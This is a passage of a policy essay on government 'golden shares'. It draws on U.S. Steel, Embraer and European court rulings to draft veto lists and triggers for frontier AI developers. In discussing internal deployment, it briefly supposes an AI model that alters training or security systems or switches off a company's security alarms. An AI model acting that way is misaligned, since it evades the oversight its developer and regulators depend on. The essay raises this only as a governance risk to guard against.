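The charter bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, from serving as President Trump's designee, and it lists three people by name, including Ancora's chief executive. The drafters evidently foresaw that someone might use the veto to settle a business dispute, but Article VI contains no similar protection against using it for political advantage.

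It was also unclear at first whether this was a golden share in the usual sense. In Britain the veto belonged to whoever held the special share, whereas Article VI gave it directly to Trump and the two departments. Plotinsky thought the Class G share might serve only as "the hook to get the director". In August 2025 Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of foreign investment, said in a radio interview on WTJX (2025) that the government did not appear to hold an equity stake, only a set of special governance rights.

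### Granite City, September 2025

Granite City Works is a plant in southern Illinois, near St. Louis, with about 800 workers. U.S. Steel shut down the plant's last working blast furnace in 2023, so Granite City no longer made raw steel. It processed slabs from elsewhere into sheet steel for cars, pipes, containers and buildings.

In early September 2025, less than three months after the merger, U.S. Steel told the workers at Granite City that it would stop processing slabs there in November. It planned to concentrate that work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It said it would not lay off the workers or cut their pay, although *Tools of Statecraft* describes them as about to be out of work.

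When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, learned of the plan, he called Dave Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive. Lutnick told him that he would not allow operations to cease and that Trump would use the golden share, according to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. In a television interview, Lutnick called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense".

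On 19 September U.S. Steel announced that it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". It said it had found "a solution" but did not explain it, and declined to discuss the government's part in the decision. Three days later the White House confirmed that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025).

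*Tools of Statecraft* treats this as an exercise of the veto, but by the White House's own account Trump did not have to formally refuse consent. Ian Lang had similarly deterred Southern Company in 1996 by publicly announcing that he would keep the special share in National Power. Lutnick instead warned U.S. Steel by telephone, though he also discussed the veto in a television interview on 11 September, eight days before the company reversed course.

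U.S. Steel was still complying in April 2026, according to *Tools of Statecraft*. Other interventions of this kind could easily go unnoticed. A company that drops a plan after a private warning has no reason to publicise it, and the government does not have to publish its consents and refusals under Article VI.

### The November letter

On 20 November 2025 Trump made the arrangements more formal in a letter to the company's general counsel, which the government published in the Federal Register. He stated that he held the Class G share. He named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as his designee, and appointed David Shapiro as the share's director (Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Both men keep these roles while they remain government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise.

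The letter cites a sixth version of the charter, but the June text was the fifth, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. The letter places the designee's powers and the right to appoint a director in the same article of the charter. The company may therefore have attached the veto to the share itself, which would make the arrangement closer to a conventional golden share.

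Shapiro's appointment also showed what the companies had meant by an "independent" director. He was chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, which promotes large investments in the United States. He is independent of Nippon Steel but works for the administration that holds the veto.

The committee had worried about a loss of national steelmaking capacity, but Trump described the share's purpose more broadly. He wrote that American national security depended on the continued operation of U.S. Steel and its various American plants, and that the share let the president oversee the company's activities and make sure the plants kept running. On his account, keeping any of the plants open is a matter of national security, so an official would need no further justification for defending a particular plant.

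### Was Granite City mission creep?

Lutnick was enforcing a three-month-old promise in U.S. Steel's charter. The company had agreed not to close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 2027 without consent, but then announced a plan that looked very much like idling it. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments.

U.S. Steel maintained that it had fully complied with the agreement, and it may have had an argument, because Article VI allows a "Temporary Idling" and the company intended to keep the workers on its payroll. But in June Lutnick had described this exception as covering normal pauses for safety, upgrades and similar reasons, which would not obviously include moving the plant's work to other sites. The company gave way, so the question was never settled. It had good reason not to test the wording in court, since the merger depended on its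 continued compliance.

The national security case for intervening was much weaker. U.S. Steel was moving the work to Pennsylvania and Indiana, not to Japan, and Heifetz notes that the American defence industry does not rely on the company. An official could reply that an idled plant may never restart, so the country would lose some capacity to process steel even if total output held up for a while. But the charter lets U.S. Steel close Granite City without consent after 18 June 2027, eight years earlier than any other plant. It is hard to see why the country would need the plant in 2025 but not less than two years later. A wish to protect a town and its steelworkers explains the timing better.

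So Lutnick stayed within the charter, though his purpose was only loosely connected with the reason for the share. The government had widened the share's scope in June, when it turned a concern about national steel capacity into a list that included individual plants, salaries and prices. Officials could then pursue industrial policy without exceeding their powers.

*Tools of Statecraft* defends this openness. It argues that ordinary security agreements impose fixed prohibitions, while a golden share creates a continuing dialogue in which the company can persuade the government not to use its veto. It adds that the company consents to these terms, since it can always abandon the deal. Discretion can help a company. A fixed ban on closing plants could force it to keep a hopeless one running, while a holder with discretion can let the plant close. But the holder can also ask for something in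 return, as Nigel Lawson did when BP wanted to take over Britoil.

A safety share with the same design would list the release of a new model as a reserved decision and let the holder block it for any reason. A president who blocked a model because he disliked its answers about his policies would be acting within the charter, just as Lutnick was. A trigger would require the holder to find a specific danger first. If the U.S. Steel charter had contained one, Lutnick could not have threatened to use the share without first finding that stopping work at Granite City endangered a supply of steel the country needed.

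## Listing the decisions the veto covers

U.S. Steel's charter lists the decisions that need consent, but they range from plant closures to salaries and steel prices. Brazil's government has held vetoes over a shorter list of decisions at Embraer, an aircraft manufacturer, since 1994, and two large transactions have tested their scope. Embraer's list is a better starting point for AI than most British special shares because several of its vetoes apply to what the company does as well as to who owns it.

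### Embraer's closed list

The Brazilian state founded Embraer in 1969 and sold it at auction in December 1994, keeping one special share. A 1990 law let the government keep such shares in the companies it privatised, with vetoes over matters that each company's by-laws had to specify. The bill that reached the president would have given every special share a veto over prices, transfers of control and any charter amendment, "among others". Pela (2008) recounts in *Origem e desenvolvimento das golden shares* that the president struck out that clause. He called the powers excessive, said they would lower the value of control of the companies, and wanted the vetoes to depend on each company's circumstances.

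Embraer's *By-Laws*, which serve as its charter, now give the government a veto over:

- a change in the company's name or corporate purpose;
- changes to the logo or its use;
- the creation or alteration of military programmes, whether or not Brazil takes part in them;
- training third parties in technology for military programmes;
- ending the supply of spare parts for military aircraft;
- a transfer of control of the company;
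- amendments to this list and to certain other by-laws, such as the limits on shareholders' votes.

The veto over Embraer's logo has no obvious connection with security, but the vetoes over military matters are useful precedents. The veto over training covers know-how, which can leave a company even if no shares are sold. The spare-parts veto in effect requires Embraer to keep supplying parts unless the government lets it stop. The veto over military programmes is worded much more loosely. Read literally, it covers even a small change to an aircraft that Embraer is building for a foreign air force.

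When Embraer's board approves a decision on the list, the chairman notifies the government-appointed director, and the company notifies the economy ministry at the same time. The government has 30 days to answer. If it vetoes the decision, the board has to reconsider. If it approves or doesn't answer, the board can confirm the decision. Some decisions also need a shareholders' vote, where the government may use its veto again.

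This is close to a right of opposition, where the company decides for itself but the holder can object within a fixed time. U.S. Steel needs prior approval, so it must wait for written consent, however long that takes. Embraer's rule protects the company from a government that has lost track of its share, as the British Treasury seems to have done. The drawback for a safety share is that a holder who overlooked a notice would lose the chance to object. The 30 days would suit a model release reasonably well, and match the longest testing period in Trump's June 2026 order. The second veto, at the shareholders' meeting, would rarely apply to a release.

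### Did selling 20% transfer control?

In 1999 a French consortium agreed to buy 20% of Embraer for $209 million and take two of the 13 board seats, according to Aviation Week's *French Firms Get 20 Percent Stake in Embraer*. The Bozano Simonsen group and two Brazilian pension funds kept control. Pela writes that the government wanted to veto the sale. Aviation Week's *Brazilian Government Okays Sale Of Embraer Shares To French Group* notes that some news reports had said the air force opposed it for "reasons of national security".

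The list contained no veto over foreign investment as such, so the dispute was over whether the sale transferred control. Embraer's president, Maurício Botelho, told senators in February 2000 that it did not. He said the three Brazilian shareholders still ran the company together and the French directors could not block their decisions. Botelho had an obvious interest in the sale. But he could also cite an opinion from the government's own attorney general, published two weeks earlier, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da Quinta Reunião da Comissão de Assuntos Econômicos* (2000), the record of that hearing, and the sale stood.

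Here the closed list did limit the government. Officials had a plausible security worry about foreigners buying into a maker of military aircraft, but the by-laws used the word "control", and the government's lawyers did not stretch it to cover the purchase. A veto over "any transaction that affects national security" would probably have let the government win. But two directors can learn a good deal about a company's technology without controlling the company, and the narrow list did not address this, apart from the item on training third parties.

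### The Boeing deal

In December 2017 Boeing confirmed it was discussing a combination with Embraer. President Michel Temer said he would welcome investment but would veto any transfer of control, according to AVweb's *Brazil Blocks Embraer Takeover*. Officials also rejected making Embraer a Boeing subsidiary like those in Australia and Britain. Boeing then looked for alternatives that would preserve the government's veto rights, according to Reuters' *Boeing willing to preserve Brazil's 'golden share' in Embraer deal*. An unnamed source in Reuters' *Boeing seeks to salve Brazil concerns over Embraer approach* said one possibility was for Boeing to buy only the commercial business.

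The companies chose a version of that. Embraer would put its commercial jet business into a new company, owned 80% by Boeing and 20% by Embraer, according to Embraer's *Manual and Management's Proposal on Matters of the Agenda* (2019). Boeing would pay $4.2 billion for its share. A second venture, in which Embraer would keep 51%, would develop and sell the KC-390 military transport aircraft. The government would keep its golden share in Embraer, which would still have the defence and executive-jet divisions, but would have none in the new jet company.

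Boeing would not acquire any shares in Embraer itself. After an investor complained in 2018, staff at Brazil's securities regulator concluded that the deal would not transfer control under the rules on takeover offers. Embraer had no controlling shareholder, since the largest owned 14.4%, and its shareholders would stay the same. The staff were not interpreting the golden share, but anyone who read "transfer of control" there in the same way could conclude that Embraer was free to sell its main business without the government's consent.

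Salgado, Mascarenhas and Oliveira (2021), in *Fool's Gold?*, argue that the joint venture disguised an indirect transfer of control. The new company would have taken over production of Embraer's new line of jets, hired its specialised staff and received its patents and software free of charge. The government could not have vetoed what happened to any of these afterwards. In their view, the golden share would still have existed on paper but would have had nothing left to protect.

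A federal judge in São Paulo, Victorio Giuzio Neto, took a similar view. He suspended the deal twice in December 2018, reasoning that moving the business into a company without a golden share would give up the government's rights over it. Higher courts overturned both orders within days.

The government's lawyers replied the day after the second order in a brief, Advocacia-Geral da União's *Emenda ao Pedido de Suspensão de Liminar N° 5030872-58.2018.4.03.0000* (2018). They pointed out that nobody had bypassed the golden share. On 17 December, Embraer's board had approved the deal subject to the government's authorisation, and had agreed to request it under the by-law that contains the veto list. The lawyers argued that whether to object was a political and administrative choice for the government, and that a judge should not make it before the government did. On 10 January 2019, after President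 Jair Bolsonaro had met ministers and military officials, the government announced that it would not use the veto. According to ANBA's *Brazilian government clears Embraer-Boeing deal* (2019), officials had told him that the terms respected Brazil's sovereignty and interests.

The government could have vetoed the deal and chose not to, so the deal did not escape the veto. The more serious objection is that once the government consented to the separation, it would have had no further say over the commercial jets. An official could reply that the jets were never the main concern, since most of the operating decisions on the list involve military work and Embraer was keeping its defence division. That reply is fair for Embraer, but it would be weak for an AI company if the departing team was the one training the next model.

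Gilberto Bercovici, a professor of economic law, predicted that the business Embraer kept after the Boeing deal would be finished within three years, according to Leite. Boeing withdrew in April 2020 and Embraer kept its jets, so the golden share was never tested in a smaller Embraer.

The government's special share in Vale, a mining company privatised under the same programme, included a veto over selling or closing its iron ore mines, railways or ports, as Pela explains. Embraer's by-laws could have named its aircraft programmes in the same way. That would have avoided much of the argument, because the veto would have applied whether or not moving the programmes to another company amounted to a transfer of control.

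### A draft list for an AI developer

The list for a frontier developer should therefore name the work that could be dangerous and apply to it wherever it goes. It could require the company to notify the holder, and wait for consent or for the end of a fixed period, before it:

1. releases a covered model to the public, or materially increases what a released one can do;
2. uses a covered model inside the company on a large scale, or lets it alter other models, training software or security systems without a person approving each change;
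3. publishes the weights of a covered model, or gives a copy to anyone outside the company;
4. starts a training run above a set size;
5. weakens a safety or security commitment that it has published;
6. moves covered work to another entity that has not issued the same share.

As at Embraer, amending the list would also require the government's consent. The list has no item for a change of control because the share stays in the charter whoever buys the company. If a buyer wanted to absorb the developer into another company, the last item would apply.

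### Defining the company or the model

Most of these items depend on which models are covered. The obvious measure is the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. An amendment added that the computing had to cost at least $100 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such thresholds go out of date quickly. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. It can also exclude powerful ones. In the month the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which does better at mathematics and coding because it works through a problem before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below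 the bill's threshold.

The amount of computing is also hard to define. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations. A developer uses 9 × 10^25 to train a model on text and another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model is covered only if the reinforcement learning counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several similar questions, such as whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. A charter could answer each question, but the company would know the answers in advance and could plan its training to stay just under the limit.

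The veto could instead cover any model that has a specified dangerous ability. This targets the risk directly, but it gives the developer a reason not to look for that ability. It also requires agreement on which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to make the whole system depend on questions that experts still dispute.

They would instead regulate the company, for example through a law that applies to any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug that has already shipped, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does. Rules for the whole company can also address risks that no single model creates. A spy might steal an important research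 method, an employee might sabotage a security system, or dozens of small models might together do what a large one could.

A golden share is company-based because it exists only in a particular company's charter, so nobody has to count operations to know that the company is covered. A spending test could still help a government choose which companies should issue a share and decide when a company that has fallen behind may cancel its share.

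Once the company is chosen, the terms of the golden share must still specify which of its decisions need consent. A veto stops one act at a time, unlike a law that requires a developer to keep a safety plan for everything it does. The terms also need to define which models are covered, because otherwise Google would have to notify the holder about every new spam filter.

The definition could use a threshold that rises as the technology improves. A model would be covered if it scored higher, on tests named in the charter, than every model for which the holder had already allowed the same kind of decision. The tests would compare overall ability and, separately, ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, because a model that is weaker overall might contain more knowledge about pathogens. The company would have to test all its larger models, so it could not avoid the veto by leaving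 them untested. Each approval would raise the threshold without an amendment to the charter.

A threshold based on test results would go out of date more slowly than one based on a number of computing operations, but the tests would become less useful as models approached the maximum score. Neither the company nor the holder of the golden share should be able to choose the replacements alone. The company could pick tests on which its models barely improve, and the holder could pick tests that bring every model within the veto.

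### Weights, releases and internal use

Publishing weights is the easiest of the six decisions to define, because it happens at a known moment. The wording should also cover a private sale or licence, because the developer loses control of the copy. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so the wording should exempt putting weights on those computers, provided that the developer still controls who can use them. Permission to offer a model through the developer's own service should not count as permission to publish its weights, which is why the definition of a covered model compares decisions of the same kind.

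The clause would not stop theft, because theft is not a company decision. It also would not stop a customer from training another model on the model's answers, or cover the research methods behind the model, which could help a rival build its own. Adding "valuable research methods" to the list might close that last gap, but the holder could then object to ordinary scientific papers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that describing dangerous methods precisely enough to regulate them might reveal them to an adversary. The wording on weights should last fairly well, but it will protect less if a system's ability comes to depend more on the software around the model and the computing used to run it.

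That shift matters even more for public release. A clause limited to new models would leave a large gap, because a developer can make an existing model more capable without changing its weights. It can let the model work longer on each question, connect it to new tools, or run many copies that divide up a task. The draft therefore covers material increases in what a released model can do.

The word "materially" is open to dispute, and developers change their products constantly. A charter could settle most disputes by treating an increase as material only if the system exceeds a stated score on a dangerous-capability test. It should also let outside safety testers use the model before the holder decides, or the holder would have little evidence. If models come to learn continuously from their work, there may be no separate new version to approve, and test scores alone would have to determine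 when consent is needed.

Neither item applies to a model that the company doesn't release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful unreleased model to make money on the financial markets. A developer may also use such a model in its own research, where a fault in it could spread to the models it helps build. The holder of a veto over releases might not learn of the model until months later, when the company wanted to sell it.

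"Large scale" could mean more than a set share of the company's computing capacity. A percentage would stay useful for longer than a fixed quantity, although 5% of a much larger data centre is a much larger operation. A threshold based only on scale would miss a single copy of a model that could switch off the company's security alarms, so the draft also covers permission to alter important systems. That part of the clause may become less useful if engineers approve thousands of a model's proposed changes a day, because a person will have approved each change but may not have examined it.

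Internal use is also the item most likely to draw the holder into running the company. Employees use AI models all day, and a badly drafted clause could require notice whenever a team gave one a new task. Requiring consent only once, when the company first uses a covered model at large scale or gives it a listed permission, would be safer. After that, the company could assign the model any work within the limits it had described.

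### Training runs and safety commitments

A veto over large training runs would let the holder act before a dangerous model exists, which would be valuable if the danger appears during training or if thieves could steal the model as soon as it is finished. But the holder would have to judge a model that nobody can test yet, so this is the hardest item to reconcile with a requirement for specific evidence. Setting a size limit also raises all the problems of counting operations again. A clause could cover runs more than, say, three times as large as the company's biggest completed run, so that the limit would rise as the company's runs grew. It would still miss a smaller run that used a much better method, and a developer could avoid the veto by scaling up in several steps, each just under three times the last.

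For most training runs, requiring the company to give notice would be enough. The holder of the share could prepare tests while the company continued training. A power to stop a run should probably apply only where tests of an earlier model have shown a serious danger that the new run is likely to increase.

The veto over weakening a safety commitment works like Embraer's spare-parts clause. The company writes its own commitment, for example to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons or to restrict which employees can copy the weights, and the holder can object if the company tries to withdraw it. This veto also covers risks that aren't tied to a particular model. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer that quietly abolishes an internal body meant to guard against security failures, a decision that a veto over releases would not affect.

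The weakness of this clause is that it restricts careful companies most, because a developer that has promised little has few commitments to weaken. A developer that expects a veto may also publish fewer or vaguer commitments. The charter could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum list of subjects that the commitments must cover. It should also treat an unannounced failure to follow a commitment as a change to it. Otherwise, the company could avoid the veto by leaving the document unchanged while it stops running the tests it promised.

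Because the clause refers to the company's current commitments, it would cover new versions of them without an amendment. It could also preserve obsolete safeguards, because a suspicious holder might see replacing an old test with a better one as a weakening. The wording should therefore allow any replacement that gives at least equal protection. The parties will sometimes disagree about what is equal, but the company would have a standard to argue from.

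### Moving the work elsewhere

Embraer's charter lacked the last item. A developer would need consent to put its most advanced research into a joint venture, unless the venture had first issued the same share to the same holder. Giuzio Neto set a similar condition when he ordered that the transfer not go ahead without a golden share in the new company. If the charter stated this requirement from the beginning, a court would not have to infer it from the word "control".

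"Covered work" should include the people as well as the files. Boeing's new company would have hired Embraer's specialists directly, and an AI research team that leaves together may be able to rebuild much of what it left behind. But the veto can apply only to what the developer does, such as assigning the team to a partner or licensing software to the team's new employer. It cannot stop researchers from resigning, and a clause forbidding them to resign would interfere with their freedom to change jobs. It also does not bind a rival that hires them without the developer's help.

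This wording would probably stay relevant longest, because companies will still have subsidiaries, partners and contractors however AI models change. It could still be too broad, since developers often send limited tasks to outside firms. The clause should therefore apply only when the other entity could train or run a covered model independently. Enforcement rules would determine what happens to a transfer that violates the clause, but the list must first identify which transfers are covered.

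### Decisions the veto must not reach

Even a closed list, which covers only the decisions it mentions, needs to exclude content, pricing, customers and staffing by name, because all of these form part of decisions on the list. When a company releases a model, it also decides how the model will discuss politics, what it will cost, who may use it and which employees will run it. A holder who dislikes any of these choices could block the release and say, accurately, that releases are on the list.

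Pricing is the easiest decision to exclude. Brazil's president removed a general veto over prices from the 1990 law, while U.S. Steel's charter shows what can happen when one stays in. A model that is safe at $20 a month is unlikely to be dangerous at $10. If cheap access would lead to too much misuse, the safeguards are inadequate, and the holder can object to them.

The charter needs more careful wording on content, because some of what a model can produce, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, is itself dangerous. The charter could let the holder consider whether a model gives substantial help with a harm the charter defines, but forbid any objection to the opinions a model expresses or to how it treats a politician, a party or a public controversy. Without that prohibition, an official could describe unwelcome answers about an election as a threat to public safety.

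The rule on customers also has to allow for safeguards. A developer might offer a risky model only to vetted security researchers, and the holder should be able to judge whether the vetting is good enough, but not pick the customers or demand access for a favoured company. Because the government is itself a potential customer, the rule should also bar the holder from withholding consent until the developer sells to a particular department.

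Background checks on people who can copy the weights are a reasonable security measure, and if the company has published a commitment to make them, the holder could veto any weakening of that commitment. But the veto should not cover hiring, dismissal, pay or the number of jobs. A developer's charter should explicitly rule out a veto like the one over salary cuts at U.S. Steel.

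## Limiting the veto by law: the European court rulings

Even if a charter excludes pricing, hiring and political content from the veto, the holder may block a release for reasons nobody can check. Several European governments had that freedom with their golden shares until 2002, when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, began to rule against them. The court approved one arrangement, a pair of Belgian shares in gas companies. The differences between those shares and the ones it rejected show how a law or charter can limit a veto.

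### Why golden shares came before the court

The EU's founding treaty prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and buying shares in a company in another country counts as moving capital. In 1997 the European Commission, which enforces the treaty, set out when government vetoes over companies could break this rule. It then took Portugal, France and Belgium to court.

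The Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006) explains the harm most clearly. The Dutch government held special shares in the telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG. These gave it more influence than its ordinary shareholding would have, so anyone else who bought a large stake got less control than a stake of that size would normally give. Investors who didn't want to run the company could also lose money, because the share price might fall if the government refused a deal that the managers wanted.

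Governments replied that investors kept buying shares anyway. In *European Commission v Portuguese Republic* (2011), a Court of Justice case about the energy company GALP, Portugal pointed out that investors from other member states already owned many of the shares. The court answered that other investors might have stayed away. It did not ask for evidence that any had, so we can learn little from the judgments about how much investment a company loses by having a golden share.

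Putting a veto in a company's charter instead of a statute did not exempt it from EU law. Britain argued that private company law governed the charter of the airports company BAA, but lost, according to the Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003). In the Dutch case, the court reasoned that the state itself had decided to create the special shares while privatising the business. A frontier developer that has always belonged to private shareholders could argue that a share it volunteered is not a state measure. That argument would be much weaker if the government had demanded the share in return for approving a merger.

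A government can defend a restriction by showing that it protects public security or another overriding public interest. To rely on public security, the government must show a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". The restriction must also be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary. The judges often accepted the purpose, since a country plainly needs fuel, electricity and telephones in a crisis, but governments usually lost because their vetoes went well beyond that purpose.

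### Portugal and France, 4 June 2002

The court decided the first three cases on the same day. Portugal had the weakest defence. A 1990 law let its government limit foreign ownership of the companies it privatised, and the Commission counted 15 decrees that set limits between 5% and 40%. Anyone, Portuguese or foreign, also needed the finance minister's approval to acquire more than 10% of the voting shares in any of these companies.

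In *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (2002), the Court of Justice considered Portugal's limits on foreign ownership, which discriminated against investors from other member states. Portugal did not try to justify the limits, but said it had followed a policy of not using them since 1994. The court rejected this defence because officials can change an administrative practice whenever they like, which leaves investors unsure of their rights. Investors in an AI company would face the same uncertainty if its charter gave the government an open-ended veto and a minister promised to use it only for safety.

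The approval rule applied to everyone, but Portugal defended it by citing economic aims, such as choosing a strategic partner for a company or strengthening competition. The court held that economic aims can never justify such a restriction.

France had a more serious purpose, which was to secure its oil supply in a crisis. A 1993 decree gave it a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. An investor needed the economy minister's approval before its holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes. The minister could also block the sale of Elf's majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo, or their use as loan collateral. France argued that in a severe crisis it would have to requisition Elf's foreign oil reserves, and that it could do this only if the company's headquarters stayed in France.

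In *Commission v France* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that France could protect its oil supplies. But the decree's only stated purpose for the share was to protect "the national interest", and the Court found that investors had "no indication whatever" of when the minister would refuse. In its summary of the three judgments, the Court added that companies need to know the criteria so that they can contest a decision.

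For the same reason, the court ruled against the minister's right to oppose the sale of the subsidiaries, even though Elf did not need approval before deciding to sell. A right to oppose a decision afterwards, like a requirement for prior approval, must come with stated conditions for its use.

Before the case reached court, France had offered to require approval only where a shareholding "might threaten to disrupt France's supplies of petroleum products". The Commission considered this inadequate. The court ruled on the existing decree, so it never said whether the proposed wording would have been enough. France later changed its rules, and the Commission closed the case, according to Agence Europe's *New infringement procedure against Portugal*.

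### The Belgian gas shares

In 1994, Belgium created golden shares by decree in SNTC, which owned the country's main energy pipelines, and Distrigaz, whose assets included gas pipelines, storage and unloading facilities. Each share gave the energy minister one power over certain assets and another over board decisions.

The company had to notify the minister before it sold the listed assets, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister then had 21 days to oppose the step on the ground that it would harm the national interest in energy.

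Two non-voting government representatives also sat on each board. If they thought a board decision contradicted national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The four days ran from the board meeting or, if the company had not properly invited the representatives, from the day they learned of the decision. Their request suspended the decision, and the minister had eight working days to annul it. If the minister did nothing, the decision became final. A board that had properly invited the representatives would therefore know within 12 working days of its meeting whether its decision stood.

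In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the Court of Justice approved both powers. The company made its decisions without prior approval, and the government had to act within strict time limits to stop one. The minister could use the powers only against specific decisions about strategic assets that threatened the aims of energy policy, and had to give formal written reasons, which a court could review. Belgium told the judges that a company could ask the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, to suspend or annul an objection.

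The Commission had argued that a veto cannot produce gas, and that Belgium could protect supplies better through long-term contracts, licences or precise industry standards. The court doubted that planning or licences alone would let a government react quickly in a crisis. It also thought that detailed standards could restrict companies more than a right of opposition limited to specific situations. A defender of a safety share could make the same argument against detailed technical rules for AI developers, though in some later cases the court preferred detailed rules to government approval of share purchases.

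Belgium's wording was looser than this result suggests. The French decree referred to "the national interest" and the Belgian ones to the national interest "in the energy sector", which is narrower but still leaves the minister wide discretion. The government also wrote the energy policy that its representatives were supposed to apply. The judges relied on Belgium's own account of the duty to give reasons and the right to go to court, which the Commission had not contradicted. They could not check that account against the minister's conduct, because Belgium said in 1998 that it had never used the powers. Copying the Belgian trigger today would be risky, because the court became more demanding in later cases.

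### How the later cases applied the test

A 1995 Spanish law required government approval for mergers, break-ups and certain asset sales at privatised companies such as the oil company Repsol and the telephone company Telefónica. Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo, an advocate general, who gives the judges an independent opinion, thought the law was close enough to Belgium's to be upheld. The Spanish law gave the government a short time to act, allowed court review and expired after a set period, according to the Court of Justice (2003).

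The judges rejected Spain's defence of the law. Two of the companies, a bank and a tobacco manufacturer, did not exist to provide public services. Repsol, Telefónica and the electricity company Endesa supplied things the country needed in a crisis, but the law set no conditions for when the government could refuse approval. A Spanish court could hear a company's complaint, but it had no precise standard for deciding it. The law's ten-year limit did not help, because a restriction is still unlawful while it lasts. An expiry date may be a sensible part of a safety share, but the share would still need to define when the government can use its veto.

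The court ruled against Britain's share in BAA on the same day, 13 May 2003. The British government had chosen not to defend the share on public-interest grounds. Ruiz-Jarabo had noted that the government's powers under the share came with no conditions and no court review. Britain took measures to comply in July 2004, according to European Sources Online. Davies (2003) thought the Commission was unlikely to pursue defence-related companies such as BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce.

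In the Dutch case, the government offered no public-interest reason for its share in KPN. It said the TPG share protected the universal postal service, and the judges accepted this aim. But the share covered TPG's whole business, including mergers and dividends paid in shares, and the government could refuse consent without applying any precise criterion or giving reasons. The government had separately agreed with the companies to limit its use of both shares. The judges still ruled against the TPG share, although the agreement allowed the government to use it only to protect the postal service or its own interests as a major shareholder.

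A 1960 law gave public authorities protection at Volkswagen similar to that of a golden share. It capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and let the owners of 20% of the shares block important resolutions, instead of the 25% German company law normally required. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each owned 20% at the time and could each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany said these rules protected workers and small shareholders, but according to the Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), Germany failed to explain why they were necessary for that.

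Germany then repealed the voting cap and the special board seats but kept the 20% blocking minority. The Commission asked for financial penalties, but the court refused in 2013 because it found that Germany had fully complied (Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013)). Lower Saxony kept its power to block decisions (AP's *EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen*). The 2007 judgment had ruled against the blocking minority and the voting cap in combination, so this outcome gives little indication of whether the court would allow a veto on its own.

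Italy's case is the most useful for drafting a trigger, because Italy had tried to write one. Its government held special powers in four companies, including the energy company Eni and the defence company Finmeccanica. After the Commission complained, Italy issued a decree in 2004 that limited these powers to listed circumstances. According to the Court of Justice's *Commissione / Italia* (2009), most of these circumstances required a "serious and actual danger", for example to minimum energy supplies, the security of essential networks or national defence. The list also included health emergencies. Investors could challenge a government objection in court within 60 days.

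Italy argued that it could not be more precise because it could only assess the specific circumstances once an investor appeared. In 1995, Sir George Young had said much the same about Britain's special shares. The court ruled against Italy because the legislation did not set out the criteria in enough detail, according to Agence Europe's *Court rules against golden share held by Italian state* (2009). Italy later replaced the system with a "golden power" law. A charter that let the holder block any AI release posing "a serious danger to public safety" would have the same fault as the 2004 decree, because it would name a kind of harm without specifying which facts establish it.

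Portugal lost again over Portugal Telecom in 2010 and over GALP in 2011. Its GALP shares gave it control over the choice of chairman, whose vote the board needed for decisions on matters such as strategy and the choice of partners. They also let it veto resolutions that might endanger the country's fuel supplies. Portugal said it needed these rights for energy security but did not explain how they would provide it. A government that wanted to appoint a director at an AI company, as the U.S. government can at U.S. Steel through its golden share, would have to show how the director's presence made a defined harm less likely.

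Greece relied directly on the Belgian precedent. A 2008 law covered six companies, including the main electricity supplier and the ports of Piraeus and Thessaloniki. When one of them decided to merge, go into liquidation or dispose of strategic assets, the finance minister had 30 days to respond, and silence counted as consent. In *European Commission v Hellenic Republic* (2012), the Court of Justice found this scheme much broader than the Belgian one. Belgium had listed specific management decisions, whereas the Greek law covered mergers and liquidations, which were fundamental to a company's existence. It also referred to "strategic elements of the assets" without listing them. Even if the minister could object only to protect essential services, the law did not describe the circumstances in which that would be necessary, which the court called "potentially numerous, undetermined and indeterminable".

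The court has since applied similar reasoning to other government vetoes. In 2016 it considered a Greek rule that let the authorities block mass redundancies, in a case involving a Greek company controlled by the French multinational Lafarge. The court again found the criteria too general and held that Greece's economic crisis did not excuse them, Scottish Legal News reported in *Legal criteria for opposing collective redundancies cannot be general and imprecise*. This veto covered how a company operates, so it is closer to a veto over model releases than the vetoes in the merger cases are.

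In July 2023 the court ruled on a newer kind of law, which lets governments screen foreign investments. Hungary had stopped Xella Magyarország, a building-materials company with foreign owners, from buying a quarry business, because the government wanted to secure local supplies of gravel, sand and clay. The court did not accept that the purchase seriously threatened a fundamental interest of society.

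### A drafting checklist

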